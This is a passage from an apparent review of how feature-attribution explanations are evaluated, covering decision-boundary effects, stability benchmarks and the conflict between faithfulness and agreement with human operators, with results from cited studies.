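The reversed ranking is equally wrong in every row, but the test detects this only at 700 and 500. At 800, removing any one sign releases the payment, so every ranking gets the best possible result. At 250, the system holds the payment until all three signs are removed, so every ranking gets the worst possible result.

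An average over many cases therefore mixes the quality of the rankings with the distance of the cases from the boundary. A model that gives extreme scores will need more removals even if its attributions are perfect. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, a low flip rate for the top word suggests that the word was not decisive. That is correct, but at a threshold of 250 no single sign is decisive, so a low flip rate is not evidence against the attribution. Testers can avoid this confusion by reporting each score's distance from the threshold and grouping the results by that distance.

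Some tests measure a distance directly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes a 2022 test that adds noise to all the important words and searches for the smallest amount that flips the prediction. This gives a finer scale than counting whole words, but the result still depends on how close the original input was to the boundary.

With more than two classes, an attribution usually explains the score of one class, while the decision depends on which class scores highest. Suppose one pixel adds 5 points to both "cat" and "dog", and another adds 2 points to "cat" alone. The first pixel contributes more to the "cat" score, but removing it leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this objection to removal tests that track accuracy, which can fail even for linear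 models, and recommends tracking the predicted score. A tester who cares about the decision could instead attribute the gap between the two classes' scores and test that attribution by counting decision flips.

### Flips and changes in probability

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, count decision flips in two language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The models classify film reviews and answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. At each of 20 steps, the researchers remove another 5 percent of the tokens and record how often the decision has changed. They report the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

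| Attribution | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 |
| Random | 0.231 | 0.238 |

Value Zeroing blanks out the model's internal representation of one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. Huang and Chan reason that no method should beat it when the test measures changes in probability, because it measures those changes itself. They expect this advantage to weaken when the test counts flipped predictions, since a large fall in probability may not cross the decision boundary and a small one may. On Mistral, attention weights did beat Value Zeroing.

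This is only weak evidence for their explanation. Value Zeroing works on one token at a time, so, like occlusion, it can miss words that are redundant with each other. That would worsen its results on a probability-based curve too. Scoring the same removals by both flips and probability would settle the question, but Huang and Chan used only flips.

Their main test hides tokens at random, with important tokens more likely to be hidden, and measures how far the probabilities of all possible next tokens shift. The researchers adjust every attribution so that the expected share of hidden tokens is the same, because otherwise a method could score better just by hiding more text. On a set of short film reviews, random attributions did better than attention weights for both models. When the researchers counted flips on the same data set, attention weights did better, scoring 0.331 against 0.287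 for random attributions on Llama and 0.355 against 0.290 on Mistral. The two tests also hide words in different ways, which may explain part of the reversal. But hiding random words could easily shift the probabilities of many tokens without changing whether "Positive" is more likely than "Negative".

### The shortest route to the boundary

Removing whole features is a crude way to reach a boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, look at the direction of the nearest boundary instead. They start with a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of $w^\top x+b$. Its boundary is flat, and the weight vector $w$ is normal (perpendicular) to it. For example, if the score is $3x_1+4x_2-10$, the case (4, 2) scores 10. The shortest route to the boundary runs 2 units along the normal, to (2.8, 0.4).

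Wang and colleagues argue that the vector normal to the decision boundary is the only one that faithfully explains a linear classification. Moving in other directions can also change the score, but reaching the boundary that way takes a larger step. The gradient of a linear score equals the weight vector $w$ everywhere, so it gives the normal direction for every input.

This can fail in a ReLU network, a common type of neural network whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Within each region of inputs where the same neurons output zero, the network follows one linear formula, and the gradient is normal to that formula's boundary. If that boundary lies outside the region, a different formula applies there, and the network may have no boundary at that location.

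A small invented score has this problem:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=5-x_1+2\max(0,x_1-2)-4\max(0,x_2-1)$$

The decision is positive while the score $f$ is above zero. At (0, 0) the score is 5, and the nearest boundary point is about (0.53, 2.12), some 2.2 units away. The gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), so extrapolating linearly from it would suggest that only $x_1$ matters and that raising it to 5 would reach the boundary. But the score starts rising again once $x_1$ passes 2, and at (5, 0) it is 6. At the nearest boundary point the gradient is (−1, −4), so $x_2$ has four times the effect of $x_1$ there.

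Proposition 1 in the paper limits how wrong the gradient can be. Let $g(x)$ be the gradient, and suppose that it changes steadily near the case, so that $\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert$ for every $x'$ within a distance $\delta$. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point, lies within that distance and has the normal $n$, then

$$\lVert n-g(x)\rVert\le\lambda\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

The inequality follows from applying the assumption to $x'$, where the gradient is $n$. So the gradient is a good guide to the boundary when the boundary is close or the gradient changes slowly. In the invented example, the two gradients differ by 4 over a distance of 2.2, so $\lambda$ must be at least 1.8, and the bound allows a large error.

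### Attributions that start from the boundary

Wang and colleagues define two attributions that use the nearest boundary point $x'$. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient at $x'$ instead of at $x$. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is ordinary Integrated Gradients with $x'$ as the baseline, so it accumulates gradients between the boundary and the case. In the example, BSM gives −1 to $x_1$ and −4 to $x_2$. BIG gives them 0.53 and 4.47, which add up to the score of 5. For images, BIG also removes the need to choose between a black and a white baseline.

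Finding the exact nearest point on the decision boundary is computationally intractable for large networks, so the researchers run several algorithms that search for small input changes that change the classifier's prediction, and keep the smallest change they find.

The test used 1,500 ImageNet photographs and two versions of the same network, one with standard training and one with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input and tends to smooth its decision boundaries. Each photograph came with a hand-drawn box around the object. The table gives the share of the attribution that fell inside the box and the share of the attributions inside it that were positive.

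| Method | In box, standard | Positive, standard | In box, adversarial | Positive, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| BSM | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

BIG did best on three of the four measures and nearly tied with the smoothed gradient on the fourth. BSM did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues conclude that one boundary segment provides too little information and that BIG does better because it uses several.

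However, the box measures plausibility, not faithfulness. On the standard network, BSM and the plain gradient differed by an average distance of 8.48 but have identical scores in the table, so the box scores are a poor guide to the decision boundary. The researchers acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect and sometimes miss relevant objects.

That distance is also used in a more direct test of the geometric argument. It fell from 8.48 to 0.41 on the network trained with the most effective adversarial setting, and the distance between Integrated Gradients and BIG fell from 17.07 to 0.69. This fits Proposition 1, but adversarial training may also shrink the gradients, which would reduce the distances even if the directions stayed the same.

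### Finding the boundary without gradients

BSM and BIG need gradients, so they do not work on models such as the merchant's random forest. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, need only the model's decisions. They also avoid relying on output probabilities, which are often poorly calibrated. Their method for tabular data has three steps:

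1. Take the training cases closest to $x$ that received the opposite decision. Draw a line from $x$ to each one and halve it repeatedly to find where the decision changes. Keep the nearest such point.
2. Generate random cases on both sides of the boundary near that point, and let the model classify them.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the results. Its coefficients give the direction from $x$ to the boundary.

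The search follows a fixed number of lines regardless of the number of features. But it requires features that are on comparable scales and not strongly correlated, because otherwise "nearest" has little meaning. LIME also fits a linear formula to altered cases, but it centres them on $x$, which may be far from the boundary.

To compare the methods, the researchers moved each case in the direction its explanation gave and measured how far it had to go before the decision changed, though some cases never reached a decision boundary.

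| Data set | Distance, boundary method | Distance, LIME | Never crossed, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Breast cancer | 2.03 | 2.57 | 2.2% |
| Heart arrhythmia | 1.03 | 2.92 | 9.9% |
| Spoken accents | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0% |

The boundary method always crossed the decision boundary, but the comparison heavily favours it because it tunes one of its own settings to minimise the distance being measured. Vlassopoulos and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since LIME has a different aim.

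In a more convincing test, with a known answer, the researchers assigned artificial flowers to two classes using two linear rules about measurements such as petal length and width. They scored each explanation on how well it matched the coefficients of the closer rule, with 1 being a perfect match. Over 50 flowers, the boundary method averaged 0.998 and LIME 0.773. LIME received only the class of each flower in this test, coded as 0 or 1, so both methods were explaining the decision. The gap must therefore come from how they sample and fit their cases.

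The choice of method can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower a prediction. For one patient in a heart disease data set, the two methods mostly agreed, but the boundary method gave the number of major vessels a large positive influence on the diagnosis, while LIME gave it a large negative one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the methods' different aims, since the boundary method explains the nearby boundary and LIME explains the probabilities around the patient. This patient is not typical, as the methods were closer across all 303 patients, with average distances of 1.18 and 1.30.

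### When a changed explanation is correct

Researchers often test attributions by altering a case slightly and checking whether the explanation stays the same. Near a decision boundary, a slight alteration can change the decision, so a change in the explanation may be correct. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise calls for measures that separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it explains.

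Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, address this with a benchmark, FASS, that compares the explanations for an image before and after it is altered, but only if the predicted class stays the same. They rotate, shift, brighten, compress or add noise to about 70,000 images from three data sets and explain the predictions of four networks. The FASS score averages three measures: similarity of the two attribution maps, agreement between their rankings, and overlap between their top 100 values. The table gives the scores for ImageNet. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change.

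| Method | Overlap of top values | FASS score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and the coarseness probably hides small changes. Even so, fewer than a third of its top values overlapped on this measure. A stable map can still be unfaithful, as with the engine heatmaps discussed earlier.

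The filter strongly affects which pairs enter the comparison. On two of the data sets, fewer than 1 percent of the images kept their class after shifting, brightening or compression, but the networks had not been trained on those data sets, so their decisions were probably easy to change. The published retention rates also conflict. The average for ImageNet is 63.3 percent, but the highest rates reported for the five alterations average only about 41 percent. The comparison is also flawed for rotated images, because it works pixel by pixel and penalises a map that correctly follows the object to its new position.

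The score can change even when the class stays the same. An image whose top-class probability falls from 0.95 to 0.51 passes the filter, even though its SHAP values must change because they add up to the score. The researchers suggest also limiting the change in confidence but have not tested this.

### Adding features to an explanation

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, leave the case alone and alter the explanation. They keep only the top-ranked features, add up to $r$ of the missing ones at random, and measure how often the decision stays the same. If $\alpha$ is the selected set and $\alpha'$ a random enlargement of it, the stability rate is

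$$\tau_r=\Pr_{\alpha'}\bigl[C(x_{\alpha'})=C(x_{\alpha})\bigr].$$

An earlier definition, hard stability, requires that no enlargement up to that size changes the decision. In one example, LIME selects enough patches of a photograph for the network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more patches changes the answer to "coral reef". Hard stability would show only that the explanation fails at three added patches, while the stability rate is the share of additions that leave the answer unchanged.

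Testers can estimate the rate for any model by sampling. Getting within 0.1 of the true rate with 90 percent confidence takes 150 samples, regardless of the number of features.

In the additive fraud model, for example, suppose the explanation keeps only sign $a$, which gives a score of 600. Adding $b$ raises the score to 750, and adding $c$ instead raises it to 660. If at most one sign is added, the three possible sets are $a$ alone, $a$ with $b$, and $a$ with $c$, all equally likely.

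| Threshold | Decision from $a$ alone | Decision on the full payment | Stability rate, $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Hold | Hold | 1 |
| 640 | Release | Hold | ⅓ |
| 700 | Release | Hold | ⅔ |
| 800 | Release | Hold | 1 |

At 800 the explanation is perfectly stable but leads to the wrong decision, because the definition of stability compares each enlargement with the selection, not with the full case. Stability rates should therefore be reported alongside how often the selection alone reproduces the model's decision.

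Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the stability rate of the form $1-Q/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the distance between the selection's score and the boundary, and $Q$ depends on how strongly the added features can move the score. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the bound falls to zero and no longer guarantees anything. Explanations near the boundary may still be stable, but only sampling can show whether they are.

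In experiments with image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods, and all of them beat random selections. On a language model that classified tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. LIME came last in FASS, so its maps can change a lot when the image changes, even though the classifier's prediction tends to stay the same when other patches are added to the ones LIME selects. The word "stable" could describe either property.

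### Attaching a warning to an attribution

A decision boundary's shape, as well as its distance from an input, can make attributions unstable. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same predicted diagnosis. Because the boundary near them winds back and forth, the gradient ranks cholesterol first for one patient and sodium first for the other. With a smoother boundary, both patients would get similar explanations.

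Their method, GPEC, gives each attribution an uncertainty that reflects this. It first collects points on the boundary and estimates the distance between them along the boundary itself, which is longer than the straight-line distance if the boundary bends. For two boundary points $m$ and $m'$, the similarity is

$$k(m,m')=\exp\bigl[-\lambda\,d(m,m')\bigr],$$

where $d$ is the distance along the boundary and $\lambda$ sets how quickly similarity falls. To compare two cases, GPEC averages this over boundary points, giving most weight to those near each case. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and its uncertainty from similar examples, then uses attributions already computed for other cases. If few of them count as similar, the uncertainty is high. GPEC can also add the noise from methods such as LIME that sample at random.

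Hill and colleagues checked GPEC by simplifying models, which should smooth their decision boundaries. On German credit data, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.665 to 0.250 as they penalised complexity more heavily. The uncertainty from BayesSHAP, which measures sampling noise, barely changed (0.019 to 0.018). On a set of small colour photographs, GPEC's estimate also barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

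These results show that GPEC usually responds to the complexity it was designed to detect, but not that attributions with high uncertainty are less faithful or that a warning would help an operator. Once it has sampled the boundary, the method takes 0.07 seconds for 100 explanations on the credit data, which is fast enough for a live display.

### Queues of cases near a threshold

These measurements are most delicate for cases near a threshold, and review queues concentrate those cases. Every payment in the online merchant's review range, from 500 to 617, lies within about 59 points of a threshold. The system decides most payments automatically, so a random sample would consist mostly of payments that analysts never see. Testers should therefore run the test separately on the queue.

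Flip counts probably wouldn't distinguish attribution methods well there. If a payment is 40 points from a threshold, removing any feature that moves the score more than 40 points toward it flips the decision, so good and mediocre rankings may tie, as they did at a threshold of 800. Score-based tests can still distinguish them. A boundary explanation would need a separate search for each of the two thresholds.

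Filtering pairs by decision, as FASS does, is also less appropriate for this system. In an image classifier, a new predicted class usually means that the attribution explains a different score. The merchant uses one fraud score, so the attribution explains the same score on both sides of each threshold. Two nearly identical payments scoring 499 and 501 get different decisions, but their attributions should be similar. If they aren't, the attribution method may be at fault, or the model may treat the two payments differently. A tester who discarded the pair would miss either problem.

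Analysts may also see different feature lists for the same payment. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated SHAP calculations on fixed models and found that the results generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1. But confident predictions sometimes had feature rankings about as inconsistent as random rankings, possibly because their attributions were so small that slight noise reordered them. A merchant's thresholds may also fall outside the 0.4 to 0.6 range, so the safest check is to rerun the attribution several times on payments from the queue and count how often the six displayed features change.

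## Agreement with operators as a criterion

Some researchers test attributions against the judgment of operators, such as analysts who review payments every day and have firm views about which details matter. They ask operators to name the important features, then measure how many of those features the attribution also ranks highly. This overlap, called operator agreement, measures plausibility. It compares the attribution with what people believe and doesn't use the model again once the attribution has been computed.

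The case for this criterion rests partly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Nobody knows the correct attribution for a model trained on real data, and the computed tests can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders. Operators' knowledge is available, and collecting it costs much less than running an experiment on their decisions. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020. Of the 181 papers in the review that quantitatively evaluated a new method, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

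Operators also have to reconcile an attribution with what they already know about a case. Dembinsky and colleagues include plausibility in their framework because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) goes further and argues that strict fidelity is the wrong goal, because the users in that research never asked to understand how the algorithm worked. It favours explanations that make sense in the user's situation, which may include correct information that the model never used. One expert interviewed for the paper warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine.

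Disagreement with operators can also expose a bad model. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a port scan, in which an attacker probes a network for ways in. An analyst would expect a detector to react to many short connections with few successful logins. If the attribution points to something else, the detector may have learned a pattern that will not help detect the next attack.

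### Five features for intrusion alerts

*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) applied the criterion at the security operations centre of Tallinn University of Technology. The centre uses Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with hand-written rules and raises far more alerts than analysts can investigate. The data cover 60 days in early 2022, and people labelled each group of alerts as important or irrelevant. The researchers trained an LSTM network on 16,000 of these groups to predict the labels, and it classified 3,985 of another 4,000 correctly.

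The centre's analysts named five features that determine whether an alert matters:

- SignatureID: the number of the signature that matched
- SignatureMatchesPerDay: how often that signature matches on an average day
- SignatureIDSimilarity: how common the signature is among other alert groups in the same cluster
- Similarity: how closely the alert group resembles others in its cluster
- SCAS: whether the centre's clustering program treats the alert group as an outlier

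Kalakoti and colleagues explained 2,000 test alerts with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT and compared each attribution with this list. Let $G$ be the analysts' list and $T$ the equally long list of features with the highest attributions. Relevance rank accuracy (RRA) is the share of the analysts' features that appear in $T$, and relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the total attribution that falls on the analysts' features:

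$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|T\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i}{\sum_{i}\phi_i}$$

An alert's rank accuracy is 0.6 if three of its top five features are on the list. These two scores measure agreement with people, though the researchers call them "reliability".

They also ran two faithfulness tests. One was the faithfulness correlation discussed earlier, where 1 is the best possible result. The other was monotonicity. The formula in the paper compares two alerts, $x$ and $x'$, where no feature has a higher value in $x$ than in $x'$. If a set of features has a larger total attribution in $x'$, removing it should lower the score of $x'$ by at least as much:

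$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\le\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x')\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\le f(x')-f(x'_{\setminus S})$$

The results section describes a different procedure, which adds features one at a time in order of importance and tracks how the model's probability changes. Each percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of alerts out of 2,000, so the test probably scored each alert as a pass or a fail.

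| Method | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy (standard deviation) | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.675 | 0.781 (25.281) | 0.756 | 78.35% |
| LIME | 0.525 | 0.623 (9.701) | 0.421 | 59.55% |
| SHAP | 0.474 | 0.653 (3.833) | 0.396 | 64.45% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.341 | 0.594 (0.684) | 0.176 | 73.70% |

On average, DeepLIFT's top five included 3.4 of the analysts' features and Integrated Gradients' included 1.7. The model could use about 42 features in the data set, so a random ranking would include about 0.6. All four methods therefore agreed with the analysts much more than a random ranking would.

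Rank accuracy and faithfulness correlation put the four methods in the same order, which is the study's best evidence that analysts' opinions can substitute for a test of the model. This evidence is weak, because four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would match completely one time in 24. Monotonicity also puts DeepLIFT first but reverses the order of the other three. Averages for whole methods do not show that an attribution closer to the analysts' list is more faithful for a particular alert. Basu and Chakraborty looked for such a relationship in individual texts and found none.

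Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the overlap with the analysts' features validates the attribution methods. Their conclusion depends on how well the two agreement scores work.

### What the overlap scores reward

Attributions can be negative, so the total in the denominator of mass accuracy can be close to zero. If the features on the list contribute 0.5 and all the others contribute −0.49, mass accuracy is 0.5/0.01, or 50, although a share should never exceed 1. If the others contribute −0.51, it is −50. For SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the total is the difference between the alert's score and the baseline score, so this problem can arise whenever those two scores are close, even if the attribution is good.

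DeepLIFT's standard deviation of 25.3 suggests that this happened in the study. A single alert with a mass accuracy of about 1,130 would produce that much spread among 2,000 alerts and raise the average by 0.57. DeepLIFT's lead over SHAP is only 0.13, so it means very little. The researchers also compared the methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which limits the influence of extreme values, and DeepLIFT still came first. But this test treats a value of 50 as better than a value of 1, so it cannot correct the flaw in the measure.

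Both scores come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark for models that answer questions about computer-generated images. It converts every heatmap to positive values before scoring, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. Taking absolute values would do the same for the alerts. The example that scored 50 would then score 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51.

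The sign of an attribution can also distort rank accuracy. As written, the formula sorts features by their signed attributions, so a feature on the analysts' list that strongly lowers the score counts as a miss. DeepLIFT gave SCAS a negative attribution in the one alert the researchers show. The published figures also don't quite fit the formula. With five features on the list, every alert's rank accuracy is a multiple of 0.2, so an average of 0.6754 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.097. The paper reports 0.0897 for DeepLIFT, so the software may have calculated something slightly different from the formula.

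A more basic difference is that CLEVR-XAI has a separate correct attribution for each question, while the Tallinn analysts listed the same five features for every alert. If a CLEVR-XAI question asks what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, the relevant pixels are those of that sphere. In the SHAP explanation of an important alert, the internal and external ports are among the features that raised the score. Neither is on the analysts' list, so an attribution that correctly ranks them highly scores lower. A program that printed the five listed features beside every alert, without using the model, would have perfect rank accuracy.

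People also assigned the labels that the network learned to predict. If they relied on the signature and the clustering result when they labelled alerts, an accurate model will probably rely on those features too. High agreement might then show mainly that the model has learned to imitate the labellers. If the labellers and the analysts overlook the same evidence, the model will learn to overlook it too, and a faithful attribution will still match the analysts' list.

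### Persuasion and the model's own reasons

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* rules out human judgement in faithfulness tests. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its output, so they cannot tell whether the explanation is accurate. The same objection applies to lists that people write in advance, which describe how a person would decide. An explanation should also be accurate when the model decides differently or gets the answer wrong.

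Jacovi and Goldberg developed the objection in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They argue that plausibility serves the wrong purpose, because it persuades people that the decision was right, whereas a person reading an explanation wants to understand the decision. They say that when the model is wrong, the difference between these two purposes is like the difference between an honest mistake and a lie.

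They illustrate the danger with an invented system that selects words from a film review and then predicts from those words whether the review is positive. Its developers trained it to select the kinds of words people mark as important. A reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The system predicts a negative review because of the word "Iran", and replacing it with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. But people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so the system selects "disappointed" instead. An operator would probably agree with that choice, and high operator agreement would help hide the system's prejudice.

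*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* answers six common reasons for using the criterion:

| Reason for using plausibility | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plausible explanations are easier to understand. | Better forms of explanation can also improve understanding. |
| They make the system more transparent. | Transparency depends on faithfulness. |
| They increase trust. | They also increase trust in wrong outputs, which can damage trust in the whole system. |
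| People judge each other's explanations this way. | Machines decide differently, so a person's reasons are not the correct answer for a machine. |
| They show that the model learned the same features as people. | That is a merit of the model, not of the attribution method. |
| They indicate good predictions. | Current methods do not guarantee this link. |

The reply about trust matters most for decision support. The paper defines a "misleading explanation" as a plausible explanation of a wrong output. Such explanations can occur even when the attribution is faithful, because a model can use sensible features and still produce the wrong answer. Choosing attribution methods by their plausibility makes misleading explanations more common. The paper also cites an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which manipulated explanations increased the trust of 47 law students in an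 unfair model for bail decisions.

Faithful attributions can still look plausible. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six attribution methods on three text classification tasks and found that Shapley values and LIME did well on both criteria. In place of human experts, they used the language model GPT-4 to rank the words based on its own interpretation of the text. They first checked its rankings against those of one researcher, on 74 to 86 texts per comparison, and found rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86.

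On the two tasks with short texts, Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60 percent of their top four words with GPT-4. This is limited evidence of plausibility, because the texts averaged only seven to nine words, so four words chosen at random would include roughly half of GPT-4's top four. Over the full rankings, the correlations with GPT-4 were weak.

The faithfulness results are more interesting. On newsgroup posts, Lu and Ma removed the top-ranked words and measured comprehensiveness for the language model BERT.

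| Source of the ranking | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 |
| LIME | 0.688 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 |

GPT-4 had no access to BERT, yet its guesses did much better than Integrated Gradients. When a model performs well on a familiar task, a sensible guess about what it uses can be quite accurate. This supports operator agreement as a criterion, but only for models that work as people expect. Such a guess would have failed for the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, which had learned from words in the message headers.

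### Sound and unsound models

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* separates model quality from attribution quality. Here, a sound model is one that decides for reasons an expert would accept. The table adapts the paper's four combinations to an operator who sees only the attribution.

| Model | Attribution | Expected agreement | Risk for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
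| Sound | Faithful | High | Little, if the output is also right |
| Sound | Unfaithful | Low | Distrusting a good model |
| Unsound | Faithful | Low | Blaming the attribution and keeping the model |
| Unsound | Unfaithful | Either | Trusting a bad model if agreement is high |

High agreement can occur when the model is sound and the attribution is faithful, or when the model is flawed and the attribution is unfaithful. Low agreement can occur with any combination except the first. An operator therefore needs independent evidence about either the model or the attribution before using agreement to judge the other.

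If tests have already shown that an attribution is faithful, its agreement with operators can be used to check the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites a similar criticism that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness. If developers know that the model is sound, for instance because they built it by hand, they can use agreement to check the attribution instead. The Tallinn study falls between these two situations. The network's accuracy suggests that it is sound, at least by the standard of the labels, so the low agreement of Integrated Gradients may well be due to the method. The method's low faithfulness correlation supports this, but its high monotonicity does not.

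*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows that agreement can change greatly while faithfulness stays the same. The researchers trained a sparse linear model to recognise handwritten digits. In a linear model, each pixel's weight multiplied by its value is its exact contribution to the output, so the attribution is faithful by definition. The model scored 100 percent on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the digit. The researchers then changed the weight of the top left pixel so that it had the highest attribution for every class. The Pointing Game score fell to 0 percent, while the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51 percent.

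The attribution was equally faithful in both versions. Accuracy did not change because the corner pixel adds the same amount to the score of every digit, like the pixel that counted equally towards "cat" and "dog" in the earlier example. A person who objected that the corner has nothing to do with the digit would be right that it does not affect which digit the model chooses, but it does affect the score.

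The same researchers also produced an extreme example of an unsound model. By changing photographs in ways too slight for people to notice, they raised the accuracy of an untrained image classification network, VGG-16, from 0.1 percent to 99.96 percent. Heatmaps picked out the objects for a properly trained network but not for this one. The heatmap method would score poorly on a plausibility test with the untrained network, although nobody should expect such a network to recognise objects as people do.

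The four combinations leave out the case in which a model has found a useful pattern that operators do not know about. Its attribution would then show low agreement even though the model and the attribution are both good.

### Experts looking at real lists

Bhusal and colleagues found a possible example in 2022, when they interviewed four security experts about explanations for three kinds of model. One expert with more than ten years' experience reviewed the top ten features for a malicious-PDF classifier. SHAP's list included a feature about the file's author that the expert had never considered a sign of malware. The expert found it interesting and asked for real examples where it had helped. A score based on a list of expected features written in advance would have counted this feature as an error.

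The researchers rated the explanations' agreement with the experts' knowledge as medium for the PDF files and low for the other two applications, network logs and manipulated images. In computed tests, faithfulness averaged 0.777 for Integrated Gradients, 0.676 for occlusion and 0.667 for DeepLIFT, but only 0.217 for LIME and 0.171 for SHAP. The PDF expert was willing to use only methods that ranked the average position of images in the file first, as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did. Occlusion mostly listed details such as the time zone of the file's creation date, and it missed the counts of JavaScript code that the researchers considered key signs of malware. They gave occlusion their lowest overall rating despite its good faithfulness score.

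Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that computed metrics alone are misleading, because a method can score well while giving importance to irrelevant features. But the classifier may use features that have nothing to do with malware. If the malicious files in the training data had unusual creation dates, the classifier could have learned to use them, and occlusion's result would have been correct. Removing the date features from real files and running the classifier on them again would have helped show whether it relied on those features.

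The result also depends on the task. In the network log example, occlusion gave the most weight to the same event as the expert did, while the top event for about half of the methods was one the expert thought should not have appeared at all. Experts in the interviews rejected whole methods because of a single feature at the top of a list, but with one or two experts per application, the interviews cannot show which methods experts prefer in general.

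More recently, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed air traffic controllers two computer agents, Hawk and Falcon, directing simulated traffic and asked them to think aloud. The controllers judged the agents' reasons in the situations where the agents used them. The agents do not use feature attributions, but their display has a similar purpose. For a selected aircraft, it marks the other aircraft that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with it. Hawk follows rules and marks any aircraft that might come too close. Falcon plans routes for several aircraft together and displays those plans as well.

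In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers said it "was never really relevant traffic", since the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, the minimum horizontal separation. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

This disagreement was informative because the display shows the aircraft that Hawk's rule picks out, so the controllers could attribute the mistake to the rule and not to the explanation. They could also say what was wrong with the rule, which an overlap score would not have shown. A fixed list of important features, like the one in Tallinn, might have included "an aircraft catching up from behind" and counted Hawk's choice as correct.

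The controllers also judged more than the agents' reasons. Their judgements became more negative when an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and they distrusted some safe behaviour because it fell short of professional standards. An operator's low rating of an explanation may therefore partly reflect a low opinion of the decision. Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and do not count how often the controllers agreed with the agents. The study therefore doesn't establish how often disagreement helps with diagnosis, though it shows how it can.

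### Whether agreement should come before faithfulness

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration have proposed using agreement as one stage in a longer evaluation. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out four stages for explanations of medical images:

1. Consistency: similar images should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts have marked, such as the location of a lesion.
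3. Fidelity: the explanation should reflect how the model works.
4. Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

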